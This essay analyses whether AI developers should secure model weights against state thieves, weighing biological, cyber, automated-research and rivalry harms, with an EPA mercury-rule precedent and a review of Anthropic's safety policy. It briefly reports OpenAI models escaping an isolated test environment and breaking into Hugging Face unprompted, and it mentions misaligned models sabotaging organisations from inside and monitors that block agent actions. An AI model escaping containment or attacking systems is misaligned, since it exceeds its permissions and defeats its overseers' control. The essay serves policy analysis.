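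This objection is right about the long run, but it partly supports stronger security. Defenders benefit from a restricted release only while attackers lack the same model. If a state copies Mythos Preview the week Project Glasswing starts, it can look for the same flaws as the defenders, and it needs to find only one they haven't fixed yet. Theft therefore defeats much of the purpose of restricting the release.

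Ordinary precautions would stop much of the harm. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the attacks observed by mid-2026 mostly used old weaknesses such as default passwords and missing updates. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic attack on a company for about £65, but were fairly easy to detect. It published this a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the finding about detection may already be out of date.

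By a rough calculation, SL5 is justified on this ground if a theft would cause more than about $33 billion of additional damage. This assumes, as in the earlier example, that SL5 costs an extra $10 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so $33 billion is about 7% of one year's total. The worst single attack so far, NotPetya in 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate.

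A stolen model would therefore have to enable about three more attacks on the scale of NotPetya, or a larger amount of spying and theft. That is plausible but not obvious, since states could already do more damage with the hackers they have and mostly choose to spy instead. They might choose differently in a war. In *New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith gave American lawmakers a scenario that ends with "Pacific forces offline at the decisive hour". The harm from that would have little to do with the price of repairing computers.

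### Automated AI research

AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. A model can write the code for an experiment, run it, interpret the result and propose another. A state that stole such a model could run many copies of it in its own AI programme, and might catch up faster than its researchers could alone. The state would again be using the model itself, but any harm would come only later, from what it did with the better models it built.

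Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far AI research has been automated. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a way to rate how much of the company's research and development AI does, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, the model leads the work, doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

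To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. The ratings deserve some caution because an AI model is judging how much AI models contribute. The figure also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to a model and speed up very little if something else was holding the work up.

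Other evidence supports the same conclusion, with some reservations. PostTrainBench tests how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model through further training. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 44.7% in August 2026. Given more computing power, the winning system produced models that did better overall than the developers' own tuned version of a small Chinese model. A state trying to improve its own models would want this skill. However, in November 2026 Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own research to six models, including the two that lead its capabilities index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

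The models that matter most for research may never be released to the public. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. According to Axios, the company uses both models heavily for coding and generating data, and has no plans to release Model 2. Outsiders can't jailbreak or imitate a model that only employees can reach, so theft is close to the only way for them to gain its capabilities.

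### Would a stolen model speed up the thief?

Research also needs computing power, which stealing weights doesn't provide. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that two countries, the United States and China, control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Russia, North Korea and Iran could steal a model that does research and have almost no computing power for its experiments. This part of the case for SL5 is therefore almost entirely about China, which has the chips and the AI companies to benefit. Even China would have to divide its chips between running copies of the stolen model and running the experiments those copies proposed.

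Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster AI progress becomes when researchers work faster. Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this estimate is far too high. If staff really were four times as productive, ten times that gain would be a fortyfold speed-up, and Redwood Research guesses that about fivefold would be enough to double the pace. A stolen model of that generation would do little for a rival if Anthropic is right, but it might already do a lot if Redwood Research is right and the fourfold figure is true, which Redwood Research doubts.

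The thief's gain also depends on what it already has. Suppose that a stolen model makes a state's AI programme *v* times as fast as the best model the state could otherwise use. After *m* months the programme has gained

(*v* − 1) × *m* months of progress.

If the stolen model is only slightly better and *v* is 1.1, six months of use puts the thief about two and a half weeks ahead of where it would have been. If *v* is 2, the gain is six months. Chinese companies have strong models of their own, so *v* is probably much closer to 1.1 today. It could rise quickly if American companies automate most of their research before Chinese ones do.

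A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. A copy taken in January may be well behind by the summer, and the thief would have to break in again to keep up. However, the results of research done with the stolen model don't become outdated in the same way. If the thief uses the model to find a better training method, it can then use that method to build its own model.

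The date of the theft matters a great deal for the same reason. Part of the rise at Anthropic from less than 1% to 26% may reflect new working habits, but a thief who broke in during August would still have stolen a much more useful research tool than one who broke in during February. If the trend continues, the most valuable model to steal will be one that doesn't exist yet. SL5 takes years to build, so a company that waits for that model before starting will be too late to protect it at that level.

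Nobody has put a convincing figure on the harm from automated AI research. Anterola and colleagues don't estimate its expected harm because they don't think it leads to any one kind of disaster. It could make several kinds worse, including a dangerous concentration of power and the loss of human control over AI. They propose instead to track the rate of AI progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model departs from it. This is a sensible way to notice a change, but it doesn't measure the value of preventing it.

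Loss of control is a particular worry when a thief rushes to use a stolen model. One Anthropic system checks what the company's AI agents are about to do and can block it. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 this system examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what the agents have done and sends the fifty or so most serious cases each week to people. A thief would get the model without these systems or the staff who run them. Even careful developers can fail to contain their models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment that the company believed was isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

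### Great-power rivalry

The argument from rivalry is that American companies spend enormous sums to reach new capabilities before Chinese companies do, and a thief could erase that lead by copying the weights. The loss depends on how the leader would have used the extra time. It might have moved slowly and tested its models more carefully, or used them to gain a military or economic advantage.

This argument predates most of the evidence in this debate. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, held that superintelligence would decide military competition and that American companies were protecting it no better than an ordinary start-up protects its code. Aschenbrenner was worried mainly about the theft of much stronger future models, not GPT-4, and thought work on security had to start early because it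 takes so long to build. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts the American lead over China at only seven to ten months and argues that the greatest danger is the theft of unreleased models.

The argument has become more urgent since AI began to do research. American companies often justify moving fast by saying that China must not get there first. Harjas (2026) points out in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that this reason fails if China can steal the result. Security start-ups have broken into the leading companies within hours, so a state surely could too. If a state stole an AI that was better at research than people, the American lead would vanish just when it was most valuable, and the companies would have "no lead to burn" on safety.

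Harjas concludes that American companies should not push the frontier at all until they can keep states out. This position is consistent, and it shows that the argument from rivalry can support delay as well as SL5, since a company that can't protect a dangerous model can wait to build it. Waiting doesn't require a secure data centre, but it gives up some of the lead that security is meant to protect, and a rival that isn't waiting would catch up without stealing anything.

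In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher start from a similar worry but conclude that the security of frontier AI companies is a national security responsibility, which Washington shouldn't leave to the companies as a private business decision. This makes good economic sense because if the United States loses its lead, the whole country bears the loss, while the company that failed to prevent the theft bears only part of it. A company that considers only its own profits will therefore spend too little on security.

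Feith also points out that much of America's most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and classified programmes during the Cold War, whereas a large share of it now belongs to private companies. China's intelligence services therefore have strong reason to target those companies.

### What would the lead be spent on?

Whether protecting a lead makes the world safer depends on what the leader does with it, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Project Glasswing is the best example of a lead used for caution. Anthropic had a model that nobody else could match, and it used the time to let defenders fix their software. OpenAI's slower release of Astra is another example. Some in the industry want to go further. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies, including chief scientists and founders, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated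 AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown.

But Anthropic has not broadly slowed its own development, according to Axios, even though it may well be in the lead. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to do so alone. If American companies use up their lead over China by racing each other, protecting that lead won't result in much extra caution.

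Companies may also need less of a lead to act cautiously than people assume. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear which side they would help. If that is right, a company could do ordinary safety work with a lead of a few weeks, and a theft that shortened its lead by several months would harm safety less than Harjas fears. A long pause to solve a hard technical problem would use up months, so the argument is less reassuring in that case.

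Secrecy can make a race more dangerous. A government that can't see inside a rival's sealed data centre may assume the worst, and might then hurry its own programme, cut its own safety work or try to sabotage the other side. This loss of visibility is the drawback of SL5 that matters most in an argument about rivalry, because both governments' fears drive the rivalry.

A company can avoid some of this problem by telling outsiders how fast it is progressing while keeping its weights secret. Anthropic published its research figures partly for this purpose, and it plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. But the Chinese government may not accept evaluators the American public trusts, and nobody has yet agreed on any it would accept.

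Weight security also protects only part of a lead. Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, and SL5 would not stop distillation. Just Security has argued that the United States has its own security interest in keeping capabilities that Chinese companies extract through distillation out of China's military and intelligence systems. If a rival can get most of the benefit through distillation, protecting the weights preserves much less of the lead than the headline figure.

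Suppose, generously, that a theft would wipe out the whole lead and that SL5 lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points. With an eight-month lead, SL5 preserves an average of 2.4 months, so at a cost of $10 billion, each month preserved costs about $4 billion. With a four-month lead, each costs about $8 billion. A government that believes AI will decide the balance of power would gladly pay this. Someone who thinks the lead will be used to race faster, or who lives in a third country and trusts neither government, might pay nothing.

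### The four reasons compared

Cyber capability is the best-supported of the additional reasons. A state that steals the weights could itself use them in cyberattacks within days, and both laboratory tests and a real campaign show that models help with such attacks. Automated research and rivalry may matter much more, but they depend on forecasts about how fast AI will improve and judgements about how governments and companies will behave. These two reasons also overlap, since much of what a rival would gain from a theft is faster research.

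| Reason | Who is dangerous | How directly theft leads to harm | How good the evidence is | How long protection helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Mainly a group that gets the weights from the thief; possibly a state that lacks experts | Indirectly, through a leak, laboratory work and a decision to cause mass death | Trials with beginners, but none that compares stolen and free models in the hands of trained teams | Until open models catch up, less the time a leak would take |
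| Cyber capability | The thief state | Directly, since its hackers can use the model at once | Good for what models can do; rough for the cost of the damage | Until open models catch up, though break-ins made before then may last for years |
| Automated AI research | The thief state, if it has enough computing power, which in practice means China | In two steps, through the better models it builds | Good for how much work AI does at one company; disputed for how much faster progress becomes | Until the thief has an equally good model, though any methods it discovers are permanent |
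| Great-power rivalry | A rival government, and perhaps a leader that races | Through the loss of time that the leader might have used well | Mostly argument and forecasts, with a few examples of companies using a lead for caution | As long as the leader stays ahead and doesn't lose its methods in other ways |

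## How do several reasons combine into one case?

An SL5 data centre costs the same whatever a thief wants the weights for, so its owner should compare that one cost with the sum of the benefits. Requiring each of the four reasons to justify the full cost separately would count that cost four times.

One file holds all of a model's abilities, so securing it helps prevent biological attacks, hacking and other misuse at once. The case for weight security can therefore add these reasons together. Chatbot filters are different because a company can buy them separately for each subject. A filter for biological questions does nothing about hacking, so only the biological harm it prevents can justify it.

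Security can be increased in steps, so the combined benefits of each step should be compared with the cost of that step. Suppose that going from security level 3 (SL3) to SL5 costs 10 units and prevents harm worth 13, but that going only to SL4 costs 4 and prevents harm worth 10. The step from SL4 to SL5 then costs 6 and prevents harm worth only 3. The company should stop at SL4, even though going from SL3 to SL5 would prevent more harm than it costs.

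### A worked example

This example leaves out SL4 and keeps the cost of SL5 at 10. In it, SL5 prevents biological harm worth 4, as well as harm worth 4 from cyberattacks, 4 from automated AI research and 1 from great-power rivalry. The figures are invented, but each unit could stand for a billion dollars.

| Reasons counted | Total benefit | More than the cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reason | 4 at most | No |
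| All four | 13 | Yes |
| All except biology | 9 | No |
| All except cyber | 9 | No |
| All except automated research | 9 | No |
| All except rivalry | 12 | Yes |

A reason is sufficient if it justifies the cost by itself. It is necessary if the case fails without it, and redundant if the case succeeds without it. If *T* is the total benefit of all the reasons, *C* the cost and *B* the benefit from one reason, then for any case that succeeds as a whole, that reason is

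- sufficient if *B* > *C*,
- necessary if *T* − *B* ≤ *C*,
- redundant if *T* − *B* > *C*.

The case for protecting model weights against states needs biological risk, cyber risk and automated research, and none of these is enough alone. The case would hold without rivalry. So a sceptic who says biological risk is not enough and a supporter who says the case needs it can both be right.

Now suppose that preventing cyber harm is worth 11 instead of 4, which would justify SL5 by itself. Preventing biological harm is still worth 4, but it no longer affects the decision, because the company would have enough reason to go ahead with the data centre even if the biological argument were wrong.

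These labels also depend on the cost. If SL5 cost 8, the original case would still hold after losing any one reason, so all four would be redundant. But redundant reasons can still matter together, since losing both biology and cyber would leave only 5. At a cost of 3, biology, cyber and automated research would each be sufficient. At 20, all four together would fall short. Nobody has published a good estimate of what SL5 adds to a company's costs, so nobody can say with confidence which label fits biology in the real case.

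Combining reasons greatly reduces how much biology has to contribute. In the example, the other three reasons supply 9 of the 10 units, so biology has to be worth only a little more than 1. If a unit is a billion dollars, and the earlier assumptions about theft and the size of a catastrophe hold, the chance that a theft leads to an extra biological catastrophe would have to exceed about 1 in 3,000, rather than 1 in 300. The rough estimates from forecasters, after allowing for how rarely a thief might leak the weights, ran from 1 in 3,750 to 1 in 1,250. At those odds, biology would be worth between $0.8 billion and $2.4 billion. This is less than the $4 billion assumed in the example, but it may be enough to complete the case, provided the other reasons really are worth $9 billion.

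### Counting one harm twice

Because automated research and rivalry overlap, an analyst might enter a lost lead under automated research, as a rival's faster progress, and enter it again under rivalry, as lost time. To avoid this, the analyst has to subtract whatever the two reasons share:

*B*(research and rivalry together) = *B*(research) + *B*(rivalry) − *B*(harm counted under both).

This overlap can't change the result in the worked example, because rivalry is worth only 1 and the total stays at 12 or more without it. But suppose biology is worth 4, cyber 1, research 4 and rivalry 4. The sum is again 13, but if the harms from research and rivalry are the same harm counted twice, the true total is 9 and the case fails.

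Other pairs of reasons can overlap too. An attack that disabled American forces during a war could appear under both cyber and rivalry, and a rival government's new pathogen under both biology and rivalry. It is safer to list events, such as a blackout, a pandemic or the loss of six months' lead, and put each under only one heading. The choice of heading affects which reason looks important but not the total.

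### Reasons that fail together

All four reasons assume that SL5 would stop some thefts that SL3 would not, and that the stolen model would be better than anything the thief could download. If either assumption is too optimistic, all four benefits shrink together. Suppose the example's figures assume that SL5 lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, but it really lowers it by 20. Each benefit then falls by a third, the total drops from 13 to about 8.7, and SL5 is no longer worth its cost. If no system can seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation, as some of the experts RAND interviewed believed, the total is close to zero however many reasons there are.

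An analyst can add the expected benefits of several reasons even if the reasons share an assumption, as long as each benefit has already been reduced to allow for the chance that the assumption is false. This works because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, whether or not the parts are connected. But the case is less safe than the number of reasons may make it seem, because they all depend on the same assumption.

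Suppose that biology, cyber and automated research are three reasons to protect model weights, and each has an even chance of being worth 8 or nothing. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are worth nothing is 1 in 8. If they all rest on one assumption that has an even chance of being false, the chance is 1 in 2. An advocate who tells a sceptic "you would have to be wrong about all of these" is assuming that the reasons are independent.

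The real reasons lie between these extremes, because each also depends on things that the others don't, such as a laboratory for biology or computing power for research. One reason could therefore fail while the others hold. But a company would learn more from a good test of whether SL5 keeps out expert attackers than from another study of any single danger, because the test result would affect every term in the sum.

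### Many weak reasons

A long list of reasons can hide the fact that none of them has good support. Suppose an advocate gives ten reasons for SL5 and values each at 1.3, for a total of 13. If the advocate was slightly too generous each time and each reason is really worth 0.9, the total is 9. Errors tend to cancel out only if some estimates are too high and others too low, which is unlikely when one person who wants a particular answer has made them all. That person will probably also look harder for more reasons in favour than for reasons against.

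A company should still consider harms it can't measure well. A harm of uncertain size is worth preventing if its average size is large enough, and leaving out every uncertain harm would treat them all as zero. A better way to avoid padding the case with weak reasons is to publish a low and a high estimate for each reason, along with the evidence behind them. Suppose the low estimates for the four reasons are 1, 3, 1 and 0. They total only 5, so readers can see that the case for SL5 depends on at least some of the higher estimates being right, and can check those.

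### Reasons that pull in opposite directions

A measure that prevents one harm may make another worse. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes such a trade-off for open-weight models in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025). He wrote it soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic said it could not rule out had crossed the known-weapon threshold. He asks whether it would be bad for developers to publish the weights of models that cross this threshold.

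He estimates that publication would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only closed models with good safeguards could give such help. In most years the extra deaths would be few or none. The average comes mainly from a small added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his figure killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance would give only 30,000 deaths a year, so his estimate requires a chance nearer 0.3% or some allowance for much deadlier pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publication are that large.

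He nevertheless thinks that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside the companies could retrain open models and study how they work internally, which might help people keep control of far more powerful systems later. The public would also learn sooner what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other dangers from AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people. A year of publication would therefore prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced this toll by one part in 16,000.

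Nobody could measure so small a reduction, though it sounds easy to achieve, and publication might even add to the toll. Greenblatt himself points out that open models could help outsiders make AI more capable, which would probably increase the danger. A reader replied that safety researchers had mostly worked with much smaller open models and hardly used the largest. If so, developers could publish only the small models, get most of the benefit and avoid much of the biological risk for a while. Another reader worried that a country such as North Korea, which probably couldn't build a frontier model, could retrain a published one for dangerous purposes.

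Greenblatt describes publication as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and he does not campaign for it. But he advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against it at this level of ability. He also wants developers to remove virology data from training and to support stricter checks on DNA orders, which he thinks could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs.

He would probably oppose publication once models can substantially speed up AI research, perhaps by making progress in methods 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep running without human help. He leans the same way, with less confidence, on models that greatly speed up work on new biological weapons. A model's ability to do AI research could therefore reverse his conclusion even if its help with known weapons stayed the same.

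The argument is about deliberate publication and does not carry over directly to theft. A state that secretly copies a model gives outside researchers nothing, so preventing the theft would not deprive them of the benefits Greenblatt hopes for. But SL5 could still hold back safety research by making it harder for outsiders to study the original model. Suppose this loss is worth 4 in the worked example. If the cost of 10 doesn't already include it, the net benefit falls from 13 to 9, below the cost, and the case fails. If the cost does include it, subtracting it again would be another instance of double counting.

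### A precedent: mercury from power plants

American regulators have argued for more than a decade about whether to add up the benefits of a single rule. In 2012 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limit mercury and other toxic pollutants from coal- and oil-fired power plants. Mercury builds up in fish that people eat, and it is most dangerous to fetuses and young children, whose brains are still developing. When power companies cut these pollutants, they also cut fine particles, which contribute to heart and lung disease but were not the target of the rule.

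The side benefits were far larger than the direct ones, at least in dollars. The table gives EPA's yearly estimates, as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *EPA Reconsiders Benefits of Mercury and Air Toxics Limits* (2020), a briefing for American lawmakers.

| Item | Yearly estimate |
|---|---|
| Cost to power companies | $9.6 billion |
| Direct benefits that EPA could price | $0.5 million to $6 million |
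| All benefits that EPA could price, nearly all of them from fine particles | $37 billion to $90 billion |

The direct benefits that were given a monetary value came to less than a thousandth of the cost, but with side benefits included, the total was about four to nine times the cost. The law firm Winston & Strawn puts side benefits at about 99.9% of the total, and the figures in the table imply a slightly higher share.

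But the direct figure, a few million dollars, covers only the intelligence lost by children exposed to mercury through freshwater fish that people catch for recreation. EPA could not put a price on damage to memory, behaviour, the heart or wildlife. Other studies have found billions of dollars in further benefits from cutting mercury, mainly from avoided heart attacks, so the true value may have been hundreds of times higher than EPA's figure.

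Critics objected to the sum from the start. Kreutzer (2011), in *EPA's New Mercury Rule?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called it "regulatory bait-and-switch" because the benefits came from particles that other regulations already covered. EPA was wrong to credit those benefits to the mercury rule if the other regulations would have removed the same particles anyway. Otherwise, the health benefits were real, even if officials had talked mostly about mercury.

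The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Michigan v. EPA*. Under the law, EPA was to regulate toxic pollution from power plants only if this was "appropriate and necessary", and EPA had concluded that it could decide this without considering cost. In June 2015 the Court ruled this unreasonable, but did not say whether EPA could count side benefits. A lower court sent the matter back to the agency and left the standards in force.

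EPA has changed its answer several times since then. In 2016 it counted the side benefits and found the standards worth their cost. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, it left the side benefits out and reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the justification had to come overwhelmingly from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves. In *Deep Flaws in a Mercury Regulatory Analysis*, Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2020) objected that the agency had also ignored newer evidence of direct benefits and large changes in the electricity industry. Companies had invested only about half as much in pollution controls as EPA had projected in 2011. The limits still remained in force because EPA could not meet the separate legal conditions for removing them.

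In 2023, under President Biden, EPA again found the standards appropriate and necessary. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, EPA argued that the measurable direct benefits alone exceeded the cost, and that it also had the authority to count the side benefits. The rule could therefore stand whether or not a court let EPA count the side benefits, though nobody challenged the finding in court.

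Since then, the argument has been about a stricter version of the standards, which EPA adopted in 2024. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compares the agency's accounts of it. In 2024 EPA estimated costs of $790 million over ten years, health benefits of $260 million and climate benefits of $130 million. These benefits covered only about half of the cost, so the case also depended on reductions in toxic pollution to which EPA had not assigned a dollar value. In February 2026, under the second Trump administration, EPA repealed the stricter version and restored the 2012 standards. It counted $670 million in savings for power companies and assigned no dollar value to any harm to health, although it expected the repeal to raise mercury emissions by 23% in 2030.

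A month before the repeal, EPA had stopped putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone in its air pollution rules, saying its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. A spokesperson told Axios that an effect without a price still counts (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026). *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, agreed that EPA had tended to exaggerate these benefits but rejected leaving them out. That seems right, since a doubtful estimate is a reason to use a lower figure or a wider range, and leaving the benefit out of the sum amounts to setting it to zero.

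Non-profit groups and a coalition of states challenged the repeal in court at the end of March 2026. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the non-profits asked in May for a six-month pause so that EPA could reconsider, and EPA and industry groups opposed the request. The case was still pending at the end of May.

Draft EPA guidance from 2020, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, would suit a decision about weight security. Under it, analysts would count every benefit, list direct and side benefits separately, and ask whether there is a better way to obtain any large side benefit. If cheap checks on DNA orders halved the biological harm left for SL5 to prevent, the total in the worked example would fall to 11. If faster software updates also halved the harm from cyberattacks, the total would fall to 9, below the 10 needed to justify SL5.

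The comparison with the mercury rule is imperfect in three ways. The benefits from reducing fine particles were several times the rule's cost, so they could have justified it alone, like cyber in the version of the example where it is worth 11. Nobody has shown that any single reason for SL5 is that strong. EPA also had emissions records and large public health studies, while there is no record of stolen frontier models to use in estimating the harm from theft. Finally, a thief who can't copy the weights may turn to a jailbreak or an open model instead, whereas fine particles don't adapt to controls.

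EPA's opponents could also argue that Congress had asked only about toxic pollutants, so the agency had no right to rely on anything else. A company deciding how well to protect its weights is in a different legal position. It may count every harm it wants to prevent, unless its own safety policy ties the decision to particular dangers.

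## Which dangers trigger state-level security in companies' own policies?

Leading AI companies publish safety policies that match particular dangers with protections. The policies are mostly voluntary, but lawmakers have built on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI, lists California's and New York's frontier AI laws and the EU AI Act as examples. The policies are evidence about weight security because a company that sets a security level for a danger has had to decide which thieves the danger justifies guarding against.

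Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all treat biological weapons as one of the main dangers, but none calls for SL5 on that ground. Anthropic comes closest, recommending roughly SL4 for models that cross the novel-weapon threshold, though it does not promise to reach that level itself.

### How Anthropic's policy developed

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a package of protections for models of a certain ability. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. ASL-2 was the baseline and included defences against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was meant to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, an aim similar to that of RAND's SL3.

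In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold to its Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model would need more protection than ASL-3 requires. This threshold links biological weapons and states more directly than any other in the policy's history.

Two months later Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4, although it had not yet determined whether the model needed it. The company had anticipated the decision since its previous model, and it wanted to build and test the protections before it was sure they were necessary. It described more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights and letting staff computers run only approved software. It also began to limit how fast data could leave the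 systems that held the weights, an early form of the cap that RAND's experts disagreed about.

Biological risk therefore did lead to a real improvement in weight security, on fairly weak evidence that it was needed. But the improvement was aimed at criminals, and Anthropic ruled out the need for anything stronger at the time. In the same month, it excluded more kinds of insider from the threats ASL-3 covers, arguing that jailbreaking a model is easier than stealing its weights.

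Anthropic gave a different reason for not worrying about the theft of models that automate AI research. The lower of its two thresholds for such models covered those that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic thought the danger at that level was that the models might sabotage the company from inside, which they could do without being stolen. So in May 2025 it saw no immediate need to protect model weights against states on either ground.

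In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company says it will argue for the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

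Anthropic can recommend security measures to the industry without having to implement them itself. This makes its policy a weaker promise, but probably better evidence of what it thinks a danger calls for.

### What each danger calls for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers four dangers. One is sabotage by misaligned AI systems inside important organisations, which has little to do with theft. Anthropic recommends some degree of weight security for the other three, which are known weapons, novel weapons and automated research.

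For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue convincingly that neither using its products nor stealing its weights would make individuals or fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates, would probably be enough to address the risk from stolen weights. It described ASL-2 in almost the same words in 2025. Anthropic's own plan is stricter because it promises to keep ASL-3 or something better, but neither the plan nor the recommendation requires protecting weights against states.

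For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models well enough that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It expects this to require state-level security, "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to warn policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon. ASL-3, the minimum this plan guarantees, does not cover the most capable state hackers.

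Anthropic revised the definition of this threshold in May 2026. The March 2025 version concerned state programmes, while the current one concerns a well-funded team that lacks a rare specialist. The current wording also includes weapons with effects comparable to those of Covid-19, whereas in February 2026 Anthropic described damage far beyond that.

The threshold now covers smaller catastrophes, but only if the model helps cause them by replacing a scarce expert. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario. He worries that Anthropic will consider only this scenario and miss other ways a model could help cause a catastrophe.

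According to a footnote to the definition, Anthropic compares what a team could do with the new model to what it could do if the best AI models dated from 2023. This is a sensible way to measure the total danger AI has added, but it is less useful for judging how much danger a theft would add. A closed model and a freely available one could both cross the threshold, and a thief would then gain little by stealing the closed one.

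For automated research, Anthropic recommends protection against any user or team, "including those backed by top-tier states", and again suggests roughly SL4. It also says a developer should be able to stop malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including its chief executive. For known weapons, by contrast, Anthropic decided that sophisticated insiders hardly affected the risk.

The definition explains much of the difference. It covers models that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company tests only for AI research, partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic in effect bundles these dangers,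 which include biological weapons, by setting a single security level against great-power rivalry, new weapons and whatever else faster research might produce.

Even so, SL4 seems low for this danger. A leading state would probably make a model that automates AI research one of its top targets, and only SL5 covers top targets. Anthropic partly allows for this by saying that the level should match the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats, so the recommended level would fall if China joined one and everyone trusted it to comply.

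Anthropic's plan for this danger includes ambitious research projects on how to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. The company had launched these projects by April 2026, but research on future security does not protect its current models. Anthropic also intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of theft or sabotage.

### When AI research counts as automated

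Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Twice the normal rate means two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold increase in scale. A developer progressing at double that rate would achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a single year.

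In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI merely maintains a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed. This suits the threshold's main purpose, which is to detect runaway acceleration, but is less suited to judging what a thief could gain. If new ideas became so hard to find that Anthropic would progress at half its usual rate without its own model, and the model exactly made up the difference, the threshold wouldn't be met. But a rival with the same difficulties and no comparable model could double its own rate by stealing Anthropic's.

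On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

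Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, extensive non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out five days before the announcement. METR agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

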